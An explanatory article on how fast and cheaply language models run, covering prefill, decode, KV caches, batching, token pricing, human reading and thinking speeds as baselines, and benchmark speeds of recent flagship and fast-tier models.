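# How fast and how cheaply language models run compared with people: trends, limits and projections

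## How a language model generates text and what it costs to run

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, a document or half-written code, it computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds that fragment, and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models in data centres and sell access to them. Running a trained model is usually called inference.

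People compare the speed of inference with human speed to see how much a system can do before anyone can read its output or respond. If an AI agent edits a company's files faster than its supervisor can read the log, the supervisor finds a mistake only after the agent has built many later steps on it.

### Reading the prompt

In a request of a fairly common size, a user pastes in a 6,000-word contract and asks for a 750-word summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, though the count varies with the language and the kind of text. The contract is therefore about 8,000 tokens and the summary about 1,000.

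A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training and arranged in a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that appears often in the technical literature, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software then picks one of the likely tokens.

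Within each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token. The layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the information that can be passed on. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the machine stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

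The first stage of inference, prefill, runs the contract through the model and fills the KV cache. Because all 8,000 tokens are available from the start, the machine can process them in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic is usually the limit on prefill, as Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the summary.

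### Writing the answer

The second stage, decode, is serial. The model cannot work out the third token of the summary until it has the second, because the second is part of the text that the third must continue. A thousand-token summary ordinarily takes a thousand forward passes, one after another. (Speculative decoding, in which a cheap model guesses ahead, gets round part of this.)

Each of those passes needs the weights again, but the processor's on-chip memory is too small to hold them between passes, so they are stored beside it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a single layer of Llama 2 70B takes up about 1.75 GB, while the on-chip cache of a typical GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, holds 50 MB. The GPU therefore has to read the whole model from HBM for every token it generates.

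That leaves the arithmetic units almost idle. For a single request, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which at two bytes per weight is one operation per byte read. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), so a single request uses well under one per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

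*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates the difference in speed between the two stages by modelling a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 GB in compressed form. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds (ms). Prefill for an 8,000-token prompt needs about 1 ms of arithmetic. In theory, the rack can read the whole contract in about the time it needs to write one token of the summary, and writing the full summary takes about 870 ms.

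The KV cache adds to the reading. Every new token leaves its own keys and values in the cache, and every later pass has to read all of them back. Singh gives the size per token as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, the heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. For Llama 3 70B this is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte per token. The contract's cache comes to 2.6 GB, small beside 140 GB of weights. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book, needs 42 GB.

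Designers can considerably reduce the memory the cache uses per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that stores keys and values in compressed form, compared with 516 kilobytes for Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B. The cache still grows in proportion to the text, so other things being equal, a model writes more slowly at the end of a long conversation than at the start.

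### Serving many users at once

The arithmetic units are idle for most of decode, so a provider can use them to process requests from several users together in a batch. The machine fetches each weight once and uses it to compute the next token of every request in the batch. The batch size is the number of requests that share a forward pass.

In Epoch AI's example, generating 1,000 tokens for each user in a batch takes 868 ms to read the weights, regardless of batch size, plus about 0.5 ms per user to read the KV cache. The table shows the results for four batch sizes. Its last column is the best guide to cost, because a provider pays for the rack by the hour.

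| Requests in the batch | Time until each has 1,000 tokens | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack | Rack time per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 869 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 | 869 ms |
| 10 | 873 ms | 1,145 | 11,450 | 87 ms |
| 100 | 918 ms | 1,090 | 109,000 | 9.2 ms |
| 800 | 1,268 ms | 790 | 631,000 | 1.6 ms |

Serving a hundred users at once instead of one cuts the cost of a token by a factor of about 95, but it doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner. For every token, each user still waits for the same pass through the weights, plus a little extra cache reading.

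The speeds in the table are ideal, far above what users see. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as Kimi K2.6, the hardware reached only about 30% of its rated bandwidth, and each token took a further fixed delay of about 5 ms. With those corrections, the batch of 100 needs roughly 8 ms per token, which gives each user about 125 tokens per second instead of 1,090. Batching still saves money, since the whole batch also shares the fixed delay. The first row also overstates how much data a lone request must load, because Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its 500 GB of weights for any one token.

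In an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, compared batching to a railway timetable. A new batch starts about every 20 ms, like a train that leaves whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one batch waits up to 20 ms for the next, which takes another 20 ms to run. Each user then gets about 50 tokens per second. Pope thinks a batch of about 2,000 requests is right for a model like DeepSeek's, and at that size the machine produces around 100,000 tokens per second in total. He estimates that running without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much.

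Batching lowers the cost per token only up to a point. Each added request requires more arithmetic, which at some batch size takes as long as reading the weights. Erdil shows that, for short prompts, adding requests beyond that size slows every response without making tokens cheaper, so the provider does better to start a second copy of the model. Epoch AI puts the limit for the rack it analyzes at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, assuming the rack fits prefill for new requests into idle moments in decode. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit drops to 130.

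Long prompts also use up memory capacity, because users share the weights but each needs a separate KV cache. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. Loading Llama 3 70B leaves 500 GB, enough for the KV caches of eleven requests of 128,000 tokens each.

Within these limits, a provider can run smaller batches to give each user a faster stream. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measures the cost of doing this for a DeepSeek model on a recent Nvidia GPU, with requests the size of the contract example. At 30 tokens per second for each user, a GPU handled 2,207 tokens per second, input and output together, at $0.28 per million. At 200 tokens per second for each user, nearly seven times as fast, it handled 592 at $1.06 per million, a bit less than four times the cost.

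### Output speed, throughput and time to first token

Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one request receives while the model is writing. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users together. In Pope's train example, output speed is 50 tokens per second and throughput is about 100,000, so comparing throughput with one person's reading speed would overstate the gap by a factor of about 2,000. The proper human comparison for throughput is the combined output of many people.

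Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. It includes network delay, any time in a queue, and prefill, which takes longer for longer prompts. A service can start replying quickly but generate the rest slowly, or the reverse.

Published speeds sometimes include the initial wait. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, changed its definition of speed on 3 November 2026. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* now divides the number of tokens in a reply by the full time from sending the request to receiving the last token. Suppose a reply of 500 tokens starts after two seconds and then arrives at 100 tokens per second. It is complete after seven seconds, so its speed under the new definition is about 71 tokens per second. Both figures are correct, but a series that spans the change would show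 a slowdown that did not occur.

Many current models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before they answer. Artificial Analysis counts these as output and, if the provider returns them, measures time to first token at the first reasoning token. A model that reasons for 3,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second then takes another 30 seconds to start its answer, so the company also reports time to first answer token.

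### How providers charge

Providers sell access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests, and they bill by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, and bills reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI and Anthropic both list output tokens for a leading model at five times the price of input tokens.

Output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens because each needs its own pass through the model, shared only with other users' tokens, while thousands of input tokens go through together. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured input processing (prefill) and output generation (decode) on separate machines, each with eight H100s. A machine processed 52,300 input tokens per second or generated 22,300 output tokens per second, so an output token took 2.3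 times as much machine time, well short of five times. Pope, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes a fivefold price difference as a sign of how much memory limits decode, assuming competition keeps prices close to costs. He may be right, particularly if customers send longer prompts or get faster streams than in the LMSYS test, but a higher profit margin on output could also explain the price difference.

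Cached input is cheap because the provider has already processed it. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the machine can load the stored KV cache and skip prefill for that part. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for these tokens on most of its models, and less on its newest. Writing them to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage, or twice for an hour.

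This discount matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and sends the whole history back at each one. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for serving models, cites statistics from recorded coding sessions: a median of 142,000 input tokens per request and only 444 output tokens, with more than 96% of the input coming from the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input, $12.50 for newly stored input and $50 for output. At those rates the request costs:

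- $0.136 for 136,320 cached tokens
- $0.071 for 5,680 new ones
- $0.022 for the 444 tokens of output

The total is about $0.23. Without the cache, it would be $1.44. Output tokens are the most expensive kind but account for only a tenth of the total cost, so estimating an agent's running cost from output tokens alone gives a figure that is far too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic both halve their rates for work that can wait in a queue, and both charge double for a fast mode on some models. Pope attributes most of the premium for speed to batch size, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis' measurements. Surcharges for very long prompts are less uniform. Once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much for input and 50% more for output, as one would expect from a growing KV cache. But Anthropic charges the same rate per token for prompts of up to a million tokens on its recent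 models.

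## Choosing which human speed to compare with

The speed ratio is an AI system's rate divided by a human's rate at the same thing, with the thing named. For text, it works out as

speed ratio = tokens per second × 0.75 × 60 ÷ human words per minute,

where 0.75 converts tokens to English words and 60 converts seconds to minutes. A model writing 100 tokens a second produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. The human figure could be 60 words a minute, for someone typing, or 600, for one estimate of the speed of thought. The ratio is 75 in the first case and 7.5 in the second, so a claim that a model is "so many times faster than a human" means little until its author names the human activity.

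### Reading, speaking and typing

Reading is the best measured of the human rates. For decades psychologists put normal silent reading at about 300 words per minute (wpm), and the number spread into textbooks and software. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Marc Brysbaert, 2019) found that this was too high. Across 190 studies with 18,573 participants, the average for English was 238 wpm for non-fiction. For fiction, which uses shorter words, Brysbaert estimates 260 wpm. The older figure rested partly on a table of ten skilled readers who averaged 308 wpm, and he suspects that all ten were undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

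Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 wpm. The participants in Brysbaert's studies were mostly university students, so the general public may read more slowly. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 wpm and a community sample averaged 218.

People also slow down when they have to remember what they read. Brysbaert cites estimates by the reading researcher Carver of 450 wpm for skimming a text, 200 for learning it and 138 for memorizing it. Carver thought that readers shift between distinct gears, but Brysbaert finds good evidence for this only when people scan a page for a word, so these figures are rough.

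Speech is slower than silent reading. Narrators record audiobooks at 140 to 180 wpm, and 150 is a reasonable round figure. Listeners can follow faster speech. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which comprehension stayed high up to about 275 wpm. Someone who plays a recording at 1.5 times normal speed roughly keeps pace with a reader.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) uses a typing speed of 120 words per minute (wpm), the rate of an advanced typist copying a manuscript. In the discussion under his post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil guesses that a person writing quickly manages about one word a second, or 60 wpm. People composing a report are usually slower still, because they spend much of the time deciding what to write.

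### Thinking speed

Forecasters have measured human thought in words per minute (wpm), though there is no agreed unit for it. Jacob Steinhardt, in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), uses 380 wpm, a figure from a 2016 paper by Korba. Romeo Dean, in *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second, or 600 wpm. Dean gives no measurement to support this figure.

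Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, measure human performance in bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so their typist, at two words a second and five characters a word, produces

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

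This rate covers only what affects the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not.

The number is low even in tasks that involve little movement, so slow fingers are not the main reason for it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

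Zheng and Meister summarize the evidence as "about 10 bits/s", but the individual results vary by a factor of ten. The rate is 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out unconscious control of the body, which would raise the rate enormously. His objection is reasonable if the subject is everything the nervous system does, but leaving out balance and posture seems right for a comparison with a program that writes text.

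The bit rates also give a rough check on the two thinking speeds. At five characters a word and one bit a character, Steinhardt's 380 wpm is 32 bits per second, which is within the range for reading. Dean's 600 wpm is 50 bits per second, which matches the fastest activity that Zheng and Meister list. Dean's baseline is therefore a high estimate of human speed, which lowers the ratio of model speed to human speed.

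For text, though, comparing bits gives the same ratio as comparing words, because the bits per character cancel. A model writing 75 words a second produces 375 bits per second by the same conversion, which is 37.5 times the human 10. Its lead over the typist in words per second is also 37.5 times. Bits are more useful where there are no words to count, as in driving or video games. Zheng and Meister estimate a professional StarCraft player's rate at 10 bits per second, and note that AI players may enter tournaments only at a rate of actions that humans can sustain.

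The table gives the ratios for a model writing 100 tokens a second.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quickly at a keyboard (Erdil's guess) | 60 | 75 |
| Copying a text, advanced typist | 120 | 38 |
| Memorizing a text | 138 | 33 |
| Speaking | 150 | 30 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 25 |
| Reading to learn | 200 | 23 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 19 |
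| Thinking, Steinhardt's baseline | 380 | 12 |
| Skimming | 450 | 10 |
| Thinking, Dean's baseline | 600 | 7.5 |

It is easy to get the ratio wrong by mixing up tokens and words. For example, dividing 100 tokens a second by Dean's 10 words a second gives a ratio of 10, which is a third too high.

### Matching the baseline to the question

Silent reading speed is the right baseline when a person has to read what the model writes. A user who reads a chat reply as it appears, at 238 words per minute, needs only about 5.3 tokens a second to avoid waiting. Faster output finishes the reply sooner, which matters if the user wants to skip to the conclusion or copy the text elsewhere.

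In a spoken conversation, the highest useful speed is lower. A voice assistant speaking at 150 words per minute uses 3.3 tokens a second. If the model can write 100 tokens a second, a developer can use the spare capacity for reasoning before the assistant speaks, or to shorten the pause after a question.

Typing speed is the natural baseline for drafting. The model writes a thousand-word letter in 13 seconds, while someone typing a word a second takes about 17 minutes. But the model's speed should be calculated from the words in the finished text and the total time, including time spent on reasoning tokens. Suppose it writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and then a 300-token answer, which is about 225 words. At 100 tokens a second, all 3,300 tokens take 33 seconds, so the model drafts at about 410 wpm. That is just under 7 times the typist's speed, compared with 75 times when there are no reasoning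 tokens.

Comparisons of reading speed should use a model's prefill speed rather than its output speed, because prefill is far quicker than decode. A person reading at 238 wpm needs 25 minutes for a 6,000-word contract. A model that begins its summary one second after receiving the contract has read it about 1,500 times as fast. Dividing the model's writing speed by the person's reading speed gives a ratio of 19, which is sound for oversight but a poor measure of how quickly the two get through a pile of documents.

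The thinking baselines are the hardest to justify. They suit questions about research or planning, where neither typing nor reading limits how fast people work and the model's reasoning tokens should be counted. Steinhardt's and Dean's figures differ by a factor of 1.6, and neither is evidence that a word of human thought accomplishes as much as a word of model output. A comparison that uses these baselines should give the model-to-human speed ratio for both.

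### A supervisor reading an agent's output

If an AI agent writes for ten minutes at 103 tokens a second, it produces 61,800 tokens, or about 46,000 words. An employee who has to check that work needs about three and a quarter hours to read it at 238 wpm, and almost four and a half at 175 wpm, the slow end of Brysbaert's range.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because 238 wpm is a rate for reading with ordinary comprehension. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying for facts, which are closer to what a supervisor does. In one older test he describes, the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students had to find an awkward word that spoiled each paragraph of college-level text. They averaged 154 wpm in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those rates, ten minutes of the agent's output takes five to six hours to check. Students given a similar test with very easy paragraphs read about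 309 wpm, so the difficulty of the text matters a great deal, and an agent's log of code changes is unlikely to be easy.

The example also assumes that the agent writes without a break. Coding agents usually write in short bursts. The median burst in vLLM's recorded sessions is 444 tokens, which takes about four seconds at this speed. Between bursts, the agent may be waiting for a test to run or a file to load, and the supervisor can catch up a little. If the agent writes for a quarter of the time, it still produces about five times as much as the supervisor can read.

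To keep up with continuous output, the employee could read about one word in twenty and choose which parts to check. Skimming all of it at 450 wpm would still take an hour and three quarters, and would catch fewer mistakes than careful reading. A company that wants a person to approve every step has to make the agent wait, which slows the whole process towards the reader's speed.

### Do models think faster than people?

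Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects comparing a GPU's clock with the firing rate of neurons, because one tick of the clock does not complete any useful piece of thinking. The comparison is a common argument for a huge speed gap, since a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second and neurons fire between 1 and 100 times a second, a ratio of at least ten million.

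He estimates that an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, needs about 100 microseconds for a matrix multiplication large enough to use the chip well. A model with 100 layers performs about 200 of these in sequence for each token. That takes 20 milliseconds, so the model writes 50 tokens a second, which he describes as "not too far from human reading speed". By Brysbaert's figure, it is more than nine times reading speed, but far below a factor of ten million.

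Erdil then compares the amount of computation. A common estimate puts the brain's work at the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second. A forward pass of a leading model at the time took between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>. A computer as powerful as the brain could therefore run the model at

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 10<sup>12</sup> = 1,000 to 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 10<sup>11</sup> = 10,000 tokens per second.

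Since real models were writing far more slowly, he concluded that there was no meaningful sense in which they thought faster than people.

One commenter replied that 50 tokens a second already amounted to about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour. That is easily a hundred times what an average developer writes, and the model can run around the clock. The commenter conceded that the models of early 2024 wrote mostly boilerplate, though this is largely no longer true of newer models. The commenter also questioned using brain computation as a yardstick, because the estimate describes what the brain does, and some other process might produce equally good results with far fewer operations.

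Erdil accepted that AI systems can be faster than people, but not seven orders of magnitude faster. He also argued that output speed ignores quality, since a program that picks tokens at random can produce them extremely quickly. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any problem of some difficulty. He replied that the cost of running today's system still matters even if more efficient methods later make a cheaper one possible.

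The commenter is measuring how quickly text is produced, and Erdil how much computation takes place per second, so both can be right about the same model. The model writes tens of times faster than a person but may do far less computation per token. A person writing one word a second produces about 1.33 tokens in that time, so on Erdil's estimate the brain performs roughly 7.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per token, between 750 and 7,500 times as many as the model.

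It is unclear how much that extra work improves a person's writing. Much of it goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body running, which contributes nothing to the sentence being written, though some of it presumably makes the sentence better. A supervisor cannot use computation per second to predict how soon an agent's log will be too long to read. Erdil argues convincingly against comparing clock speeds, but his stronger conclusion is unconvincing because writing speed and reading speed are both meaningful senses of "faster", and the model is ahead in both.

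Another commenter proposed comparing how long people and models take on tasks that both can do, and estimated that the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster. Erdil objected that by this logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter agreed that this is true for arithmetic, and suggested using the harder tasks that both can solve. This seems the best way to settle the quality problem, since only correct answers are timed. But it requires a separate measurement for each kind of task, and the result changes as models improve.

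None of this limits how fast future systems can be. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, points out in *LLMs can be faster* (2025) that no law of nature restricts AI to the speed of human thought, and that an AI no smarter than a person could still be much faster.

### Parallel copies

Running thousands of copies of a model at once raises throughput but not output speed. In an example from *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, a machine runs 1,000 forward passes in parallel, but each one still takes one second.

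Zheng and Meister stress that a person follows one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A thousand copies of a language model, each writing 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second, produce as much text as 75,000 people each writing a word a second. Each copy finishes its text 75 times as fast as a person would, and adding more copies doesn't change that speed.

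Running more copies of a model helps when a job divides into independent parts, such as checking a thousand files for the same bug. It helps much less with a proof in which each step depends on the last. Each copy also gives a supervisor more to read. Ten agents writing at 103 tokens a second for ten minutes produce text that would take over 32 hours to read at ordinary speed.

Providers can make each copy of a model run faster by using smaller batches, but they can then run fewer copies. In Dean's example, 1,000 chips of a type he expects in 2027 run a model with ten trillion weights. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. A laboratory might accept that loss to finish one long chain of reasoning soon, but a company with a large backlog of routine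 documents would not.

The number of years of human work that a model's copies can do depends on which human speed is used as the baseline. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt calculates that the computing power used to train GPT-3 could instead have run it for 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> forward passes. At 380 wpm and 1.33 tokens a word, that is about 3,400 years of human thought, enough to run 3,400 copies for a year at human speed or for 2.4 months at five times human speed. The same forward passes equal about 5,400 years at Brysbaert's reading rate and about 2,100 years at Dean's thinking speed.

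## Measuring how fast models run now and how that has changed

The same model can run at very different speeds depending on who serves it. Alderson, a software developer who writes about AI tools, looked up the open model GLM5.2 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found speeds ranging from under 30 to 129 tokens a second across providers. Speed also varies with the length of the prompt, the kind of text and how busy the servers are, so a usable figure has to come from many requests over several days.

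### How Artificial Analysis measures output speed

Artificial Analysis sends test requests from a Google data centre in the central United States every six hours. It uses four workloads: single prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and an agentic task with several turns. Every provider gets the same prompts in a given run. The company varies the prompts widely because some techniques, such as speculative decoding, speed up certain kinds of text more than others.

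The headline speed comes out of four steps:

1. Calculate the speed of each request over its full duration. For agentic tasks, leave out the time that tools take to run.
2. Take the median for each workload in each run.
3. Average those medians over the past five days, which is about 20 runs.
4. Average the workloads, giving each the same weight.

A request that fails on the provider's side counts as a speed of zero. A few failures barely change a run's median speed, but if most requests in a run fail, its median is zero, and one such run lowers a 20-run average by 5%.

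Output speed is a poor guide to how long a user waits because it counts the reasoning tokens a model writes before it answers. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. Its speed stayed between 45 and 49 tokens a second, but the wait for the first token of the answer rose from 3 seconds at the lowest setting to 200 at the highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is more than twice as fast, at 103 tokens a second, but users wait about 232 seconds for its answer to begin, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At that rate, the model writes roughly 24,000 tokens before its answer begins.

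The change of definition on 3 November 2026 makes newer speeds hard to compare with older ones, such as those in Artificial Analysis' *LLM API Providers Leaderboard*, which leave out the initial wait. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the Korean-language page Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* gives 71 tokens a second under the old definition, against 45 under the new one, a drop of 37%. The new definition probably explains much of the drop. But on the same day Artificial Analysis also added agentic tasks, put prompts of all three lengths into the headline average, and began testing every workload under sustained load. OpenAI's servers may also have been busier. An undated Artificial Analysis page lists the same model at 54 tokens a second.

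The company has also stopped recounting every model's output with a single tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and now accepts each provider's own count. Two models might each write a 750-word answer in ten seconds, with one's tokenizer cutting it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300. They would now score 100 and 130 tokens a second, even though they produce words at the same speed. Converting the second figure into a speed ratio requires using 0.58 words per token instead of the usual 0.75, or the model will look 30% faster than it is.

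Providers have a reason to treat a well-known tester better than ordinary customers, for instance by processing its requests in smaller batches. Artificial Analysis forbids such treatment and repeats its tests from accounts that providers can't link to it, a check that a vendor's own demonstration lacks.

### Flagship models at standard service

Recorded speeds for the ordinary service that most developers buy stayed fairly flat from late 2025 until Fable 5.2. The table's last column divides each speed by a silent reading speed of 238 words per minute.

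| Model | Date of figure | Tokens per second | Speed ratio to silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | about 73 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | March 2026 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | about 54 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 45 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | November 2026 | 103 | 19 |

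The Opus figure comes from *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026). The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)*, which republishes data from Artificial Analysis.

The two approximate figures are calculated from advertised speeds. Windsurf, which makes coding software, promoted its own model as running at up to 950 tokens a second and 13 times the speed of Sonnet 4.5, as quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*. Dividing 950 by 13 gives about 73 tokens a second for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which puts the standard speed at about 54. Both calculations assume that the peak speed and the peak multiple apply under the same conditions, so the results could easily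 be off by ten or twenty per cent.

OpenAI's flagships appear to have slowed during 2026 while Anthropic's sped up. Part of OpenAI's decline comes from the November change of definition, since GPT-6 Astra at the older figure of 71 would be slightly faster than GPT-5.2. The change is less likely to explain Anthropic's gain, because Fable 5.2 reached 103 under the stricter definition. Anthropic says the model is up to 30% faster than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). That would make Fable 5.1's standard speed about 79 or more.

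OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 45 tokens a second describes a model that is already one release old.

### Fast tiers and special hardware

A fast tier is a paid option that runs the same model at a higher speed. The provider may use smaller batches, more efficient software or different chips. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced an early one in August 2025, when it began selling a version of its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 that ran at 40 tokens a second instead of 10.

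Anthropic followed in February 2026 with a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at roughly 170 tokens a second, about 2.5 times the standard 68. By the middle of the year, mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* estimated about 150 tokens a second for the fast mode of a later model, Opus 4.8, and about 100 for the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the top speed for a flagship model to 750 tokens a second, about 140 times the speed of silent reading. OpenAI announced this tier, called Ultrafast, on 13 August 2026 as a limited preview for selected customers. It runs on wafer-sized Cerebras chips, which keep the model's weights in fast memory beside the processor. On 1 October, OpenAI opened an Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra, this time on Nvidia GPUs. It is up to eight times as fast as the standard tier, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6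 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Multiplying the two measured standard speeds by eight gives between 360 and 570 tokens a second. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode, which runs at up to 2.5 times its standard speed. If that multiple applies to the measured 103 tokens a second, the peak is a little under 260.

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is faster than all of these, but it belongs in a different series. OpenAI launched it on Cerebras chips in February 2026 at 1,000 tokens a second, and nine days later had raised its speed to over 1,200. It is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and smaller models run faster. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full-size model was much slower but produced a much better drawing.

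Even comparing only flagship models can mislead, because they differ in size. In February 2025 the French company Mistral ran its flagship, Mistral Large 2, on Cerebras chips at over 1,100 tokens a second. With 123 billion weights, it was much smaller than the trillion-weight models that followed. In a series that started with it and ended with GPT-5.6 Sol, flagship speed would fall by a third in eighteen months.

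Nearly all the fast-tier figures are peaks, and customers should expect lower speeds. OpenAI's ordinary fast mode, which is separate from Ultrafast, runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, or about 134 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a guaranteed speed of only 80 tokens a second for that model, with a 99% target. The guaranteed speed is 50 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and 80 for the much older GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra has no guaranteed speed in this mode. OpenAI's *Fast mode* adds that requests may drop back to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Above a million input tokens per minute, customers should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

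The figure of 750 tokens a second calls for the same caution. Cerebras (2026) timed GPT-5.6 Sol on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the model spends most of its time generating tokens. The Ultrafast version finished 6.9 times as fast as the standard one, about half the advertised 14 times. If the two versions differed only in output speed, Ultrafast would have averaged about 370 tokens a second. That is still far faster than any standard service, and it is probably a better figure than 750 for estimating how much text the model produces in an hour.

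### The fastest system at a fixed level of ability

Flagship models change size from one release to the next, so changes in their speed reflect both progress in serving models and decisions about how large to make them. The alternative is to choose a level of ability and measure the speed of the fastest system at that level.

The simplest way to hold ability constant is to follow one model. According to Willison, Cerebras served Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at around 2,000 by the end of October. Since the model was the same, the whole gain came from how Cerebras ran it.

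Tracking one model's speed over time gives a fair comparison only if providers don't change its weights. Many providers quantize models, rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the machine has less to read for each token, and heavy rounding can make the answers worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the 70B model, went from 1,800 tokens a second on Cerebras in August 2024 to 17,000 in February 2026 on a chip from the start-up Taalas. But Taalas had cut the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, so some of that increase may have come with a loss of ability. Artificial Analysis now runs an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which tests whether open models lose quality when different providers run them. Cerebras says it runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights and precision as OpenAI's standard service, so the speed-up for that model should be a like-for-like gain.

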